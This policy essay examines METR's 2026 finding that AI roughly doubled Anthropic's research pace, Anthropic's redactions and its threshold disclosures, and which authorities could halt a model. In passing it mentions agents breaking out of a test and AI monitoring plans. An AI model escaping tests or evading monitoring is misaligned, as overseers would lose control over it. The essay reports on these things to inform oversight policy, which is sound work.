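*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access was limited. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe, which is the kind of figure rivals would need to verify a slowdown.

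Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

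Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Early scores that were too low would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but that they saw "signs of life".

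If doubling times shorten as progress speeds up, a company that was in the 120-day row of the table above would now be in the 60-day row. Its quarterly filings would arrive out of date by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7, even if the law and the company's punctuality stayed the same.

### What a doubling implies for the people doing the research

Doubling the pace requires a much larger increase in the work that goes into research. Cotra (2026) gives a three-part explanation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

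AI models become more capable because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For the total to reach four while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing has not grown faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much labour.

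Ideas also get harder to find, and a faster pace uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore puts the present increase at perhaps ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every actual day. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them, so the similarity between the two estimates may be partly luck.

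The smaller number matters more to an official. While an agency deliberates for 60 days, Anthropic makes about 120 days of progress at the old rate, rather than 600, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

### The evidence readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the work down, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

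METR could tell readers that it had relied on redacted information, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Readers therefore know a lot about the process METR followed but rather little about the reasons for its conclusion. METR thought readers had to depend on its judgement much more than was ideal.

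*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing people.

Mowshowitz also noticed that outside observers who see only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and then continued at its usual rate. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. The acceleration is clearest in models that SB 53 never requires a company to describe in public.

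### A figure just under two

Anthropic had reported on the same question in August, under a voluntary policy. Its public *Risk Report* stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two, Anthropic's own threshold.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private version, which METR read. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

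METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" is a true but misleading description of that figure. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. The dispute was therefore more about wording and confidence than about the result, but outsiders have little besides the wording to go on.

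METR (2026) had already warned Anthropic about its reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers. By November, METR thought something like this was happening.

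Models' abilities were also getting harder to measure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models scored so well on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

### A threshold met in a share prospectus

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thought its newest model was not close to doing. The other is a doubled pace of progress, under these conditions:

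- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate
- AI's part in the research plausibly explains a substantial share of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even more acceleration

Companies offering shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement describing the main risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's statement. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models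 and our overall rate of progress".

The admission of 2 November is the most useful sentence in the three documents for anyone designing a disclosure law. Anthropic has better data on its own models than any regulator and a strong interest in watching them, yet it noticed late. Reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers a problem cannot shorten the delay before discovery.

Some delay is unavoidable because nobody can be sure that a year brought two years' worth of progress until most of that year has passed, and by then the research behind it is finished. Anthropic's policy partly solves this by counting the acceleration the company expects as well as what it observes, but this leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

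The policy also describes what Anthropic had decided in advance to do. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" arrangement that would record critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The plans Zinner lists do not include a pause. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them alone.

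### Which of this did a law require?

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Why Anthropic or METR disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two | Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| 26 October | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards | Securities law |
| 2 November | It had done so before, and "may imminently meet" its threshold | Securities law |
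| 5 November | The pace had roughly doubled; the August report understated it | Anthropic chose to invite METR |
| 9 November | Anthropic's newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Release of the model; SB 53 does not ask for this particular finding |
| 10 November | Anthropic as a whole had met the threshold | Securities law, applied to a threshold Anthropic invented |

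Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in while it was preparing to sell shares and the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. An invitation is a fragile basis for a warning system, since METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

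Securities law required Anthropic to describe its risks to investors, but it did not require the company to have a threshold for accelerated research. A company without one could have written something much vaguer. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed the company's safety pages but not its share sale would have missed the news.

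SB 53 may also have produced a warning months earlier, if Anthropic counted the acceleration as part of a catastrophic risk and reported it to the Office of Emergency Services in its quarterly summaries on internal use. Those filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the line by 15 July, 118 days before the filing of 10 November. An ability that doubled every 60 days would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

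### Who can stop a model?

Suppose a warning does arrive in time. Very few of the people who might receive it can do much more than ask questions.

| Authority | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports and pass them on |
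| California's attorney general | Seek penalties of up to $1 million under SB 53; ask a court for an order under older laws |
| New York and Illinois attorneys general | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New York's new AI office | Write new disclosure rules |
| US federal agencies | No general power from Congress to block a dangerous model; several bills would create one |

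Only the European power directly addresses Yudkowsky's objection, but it does not cover models that American companies use only in-house, where an acceleration of research would appear first.

California's attorney general can do more than SB 53 suggests. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, Rob Bonta is asking for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. But he sued four months after Hugging Face announced the breach, and a judge still has to rule. Courts can act within days when they see an emergency, though it is less clear that a judge would see one in a chart showing that a company's research had doubled in speed.

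The usefulness of the emergency shutdown power recommended to Newsom in November depends on what counts as an emergency. If there must first be an incident, the state could act after agents broke out of a test, but not when a model crossed a threshold like Anthropic's. A broader definition would let officials act earlier, but it would also let them halt a company over a forecast, which courts and companies would strongly resist.

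So far, the companies themselves have decided when to pause frontier training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. A company can pause quickly because the same people measure the change, decide what to do and act. They also bear the cost of stopping, which is why Hibbard didn't want to leave the decision with them.

### Were the early optimists right about time?

Hibbard predicted in 2008 that progress would be gradual and that political debate would start along the way, and this has held up so far. People had years of weaker systems before the current ones, and three American states and the EU passed laws before any catastrophe. The acceleration at Anthropic built up over about a year, and outsiders learned of it while METR and Anthropic both still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. People have had plenty of advance warning so far, even if Yudkowsky was right that they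 cannot count on it.

The record also counts against a takeoff in which one isolated project goes from negligible to overwhelming unnoticed. Hanson doubted that scenario in 2006, and he has been right so far. Several companies are close together at the frontier of AI development, and each learns a good deal from the others.

But a steady rise up to now is also compatible with a sudden change later, which was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor. Hibbard's real answer to the objection was that years or decades might separate human-level AI from an intelligence explosion. Nothing that happened up to December 2026 tests that claim, or Goertzel's claim that a hard takeoff is very unlikely before an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human.

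Some of the 2026 evidence supports those who expect a jump. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasised that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up helps produce the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Specialists had also underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If specialists can misjudge a doubling by that much, their confidence that a larger jump would come with good notice deserves little weight.

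The acceleration may also level off. The measurements come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, which found a clear acceleration since reasoning models appeared in 2024, cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Choosing which experiment to run next is one such task. Cotra's own argument also allows for a slowdown, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more every month just to maintain the current pace.

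The disagreement is therefore about whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. If it does, doubling times will keep shrinking, and deadlines that look reasonable today will stop being reasonable. At a doubling time of 30 days, a company could file its quarterly summary on schedule, and the official reading it could be learning about a model with an eighth of the current one's ability.
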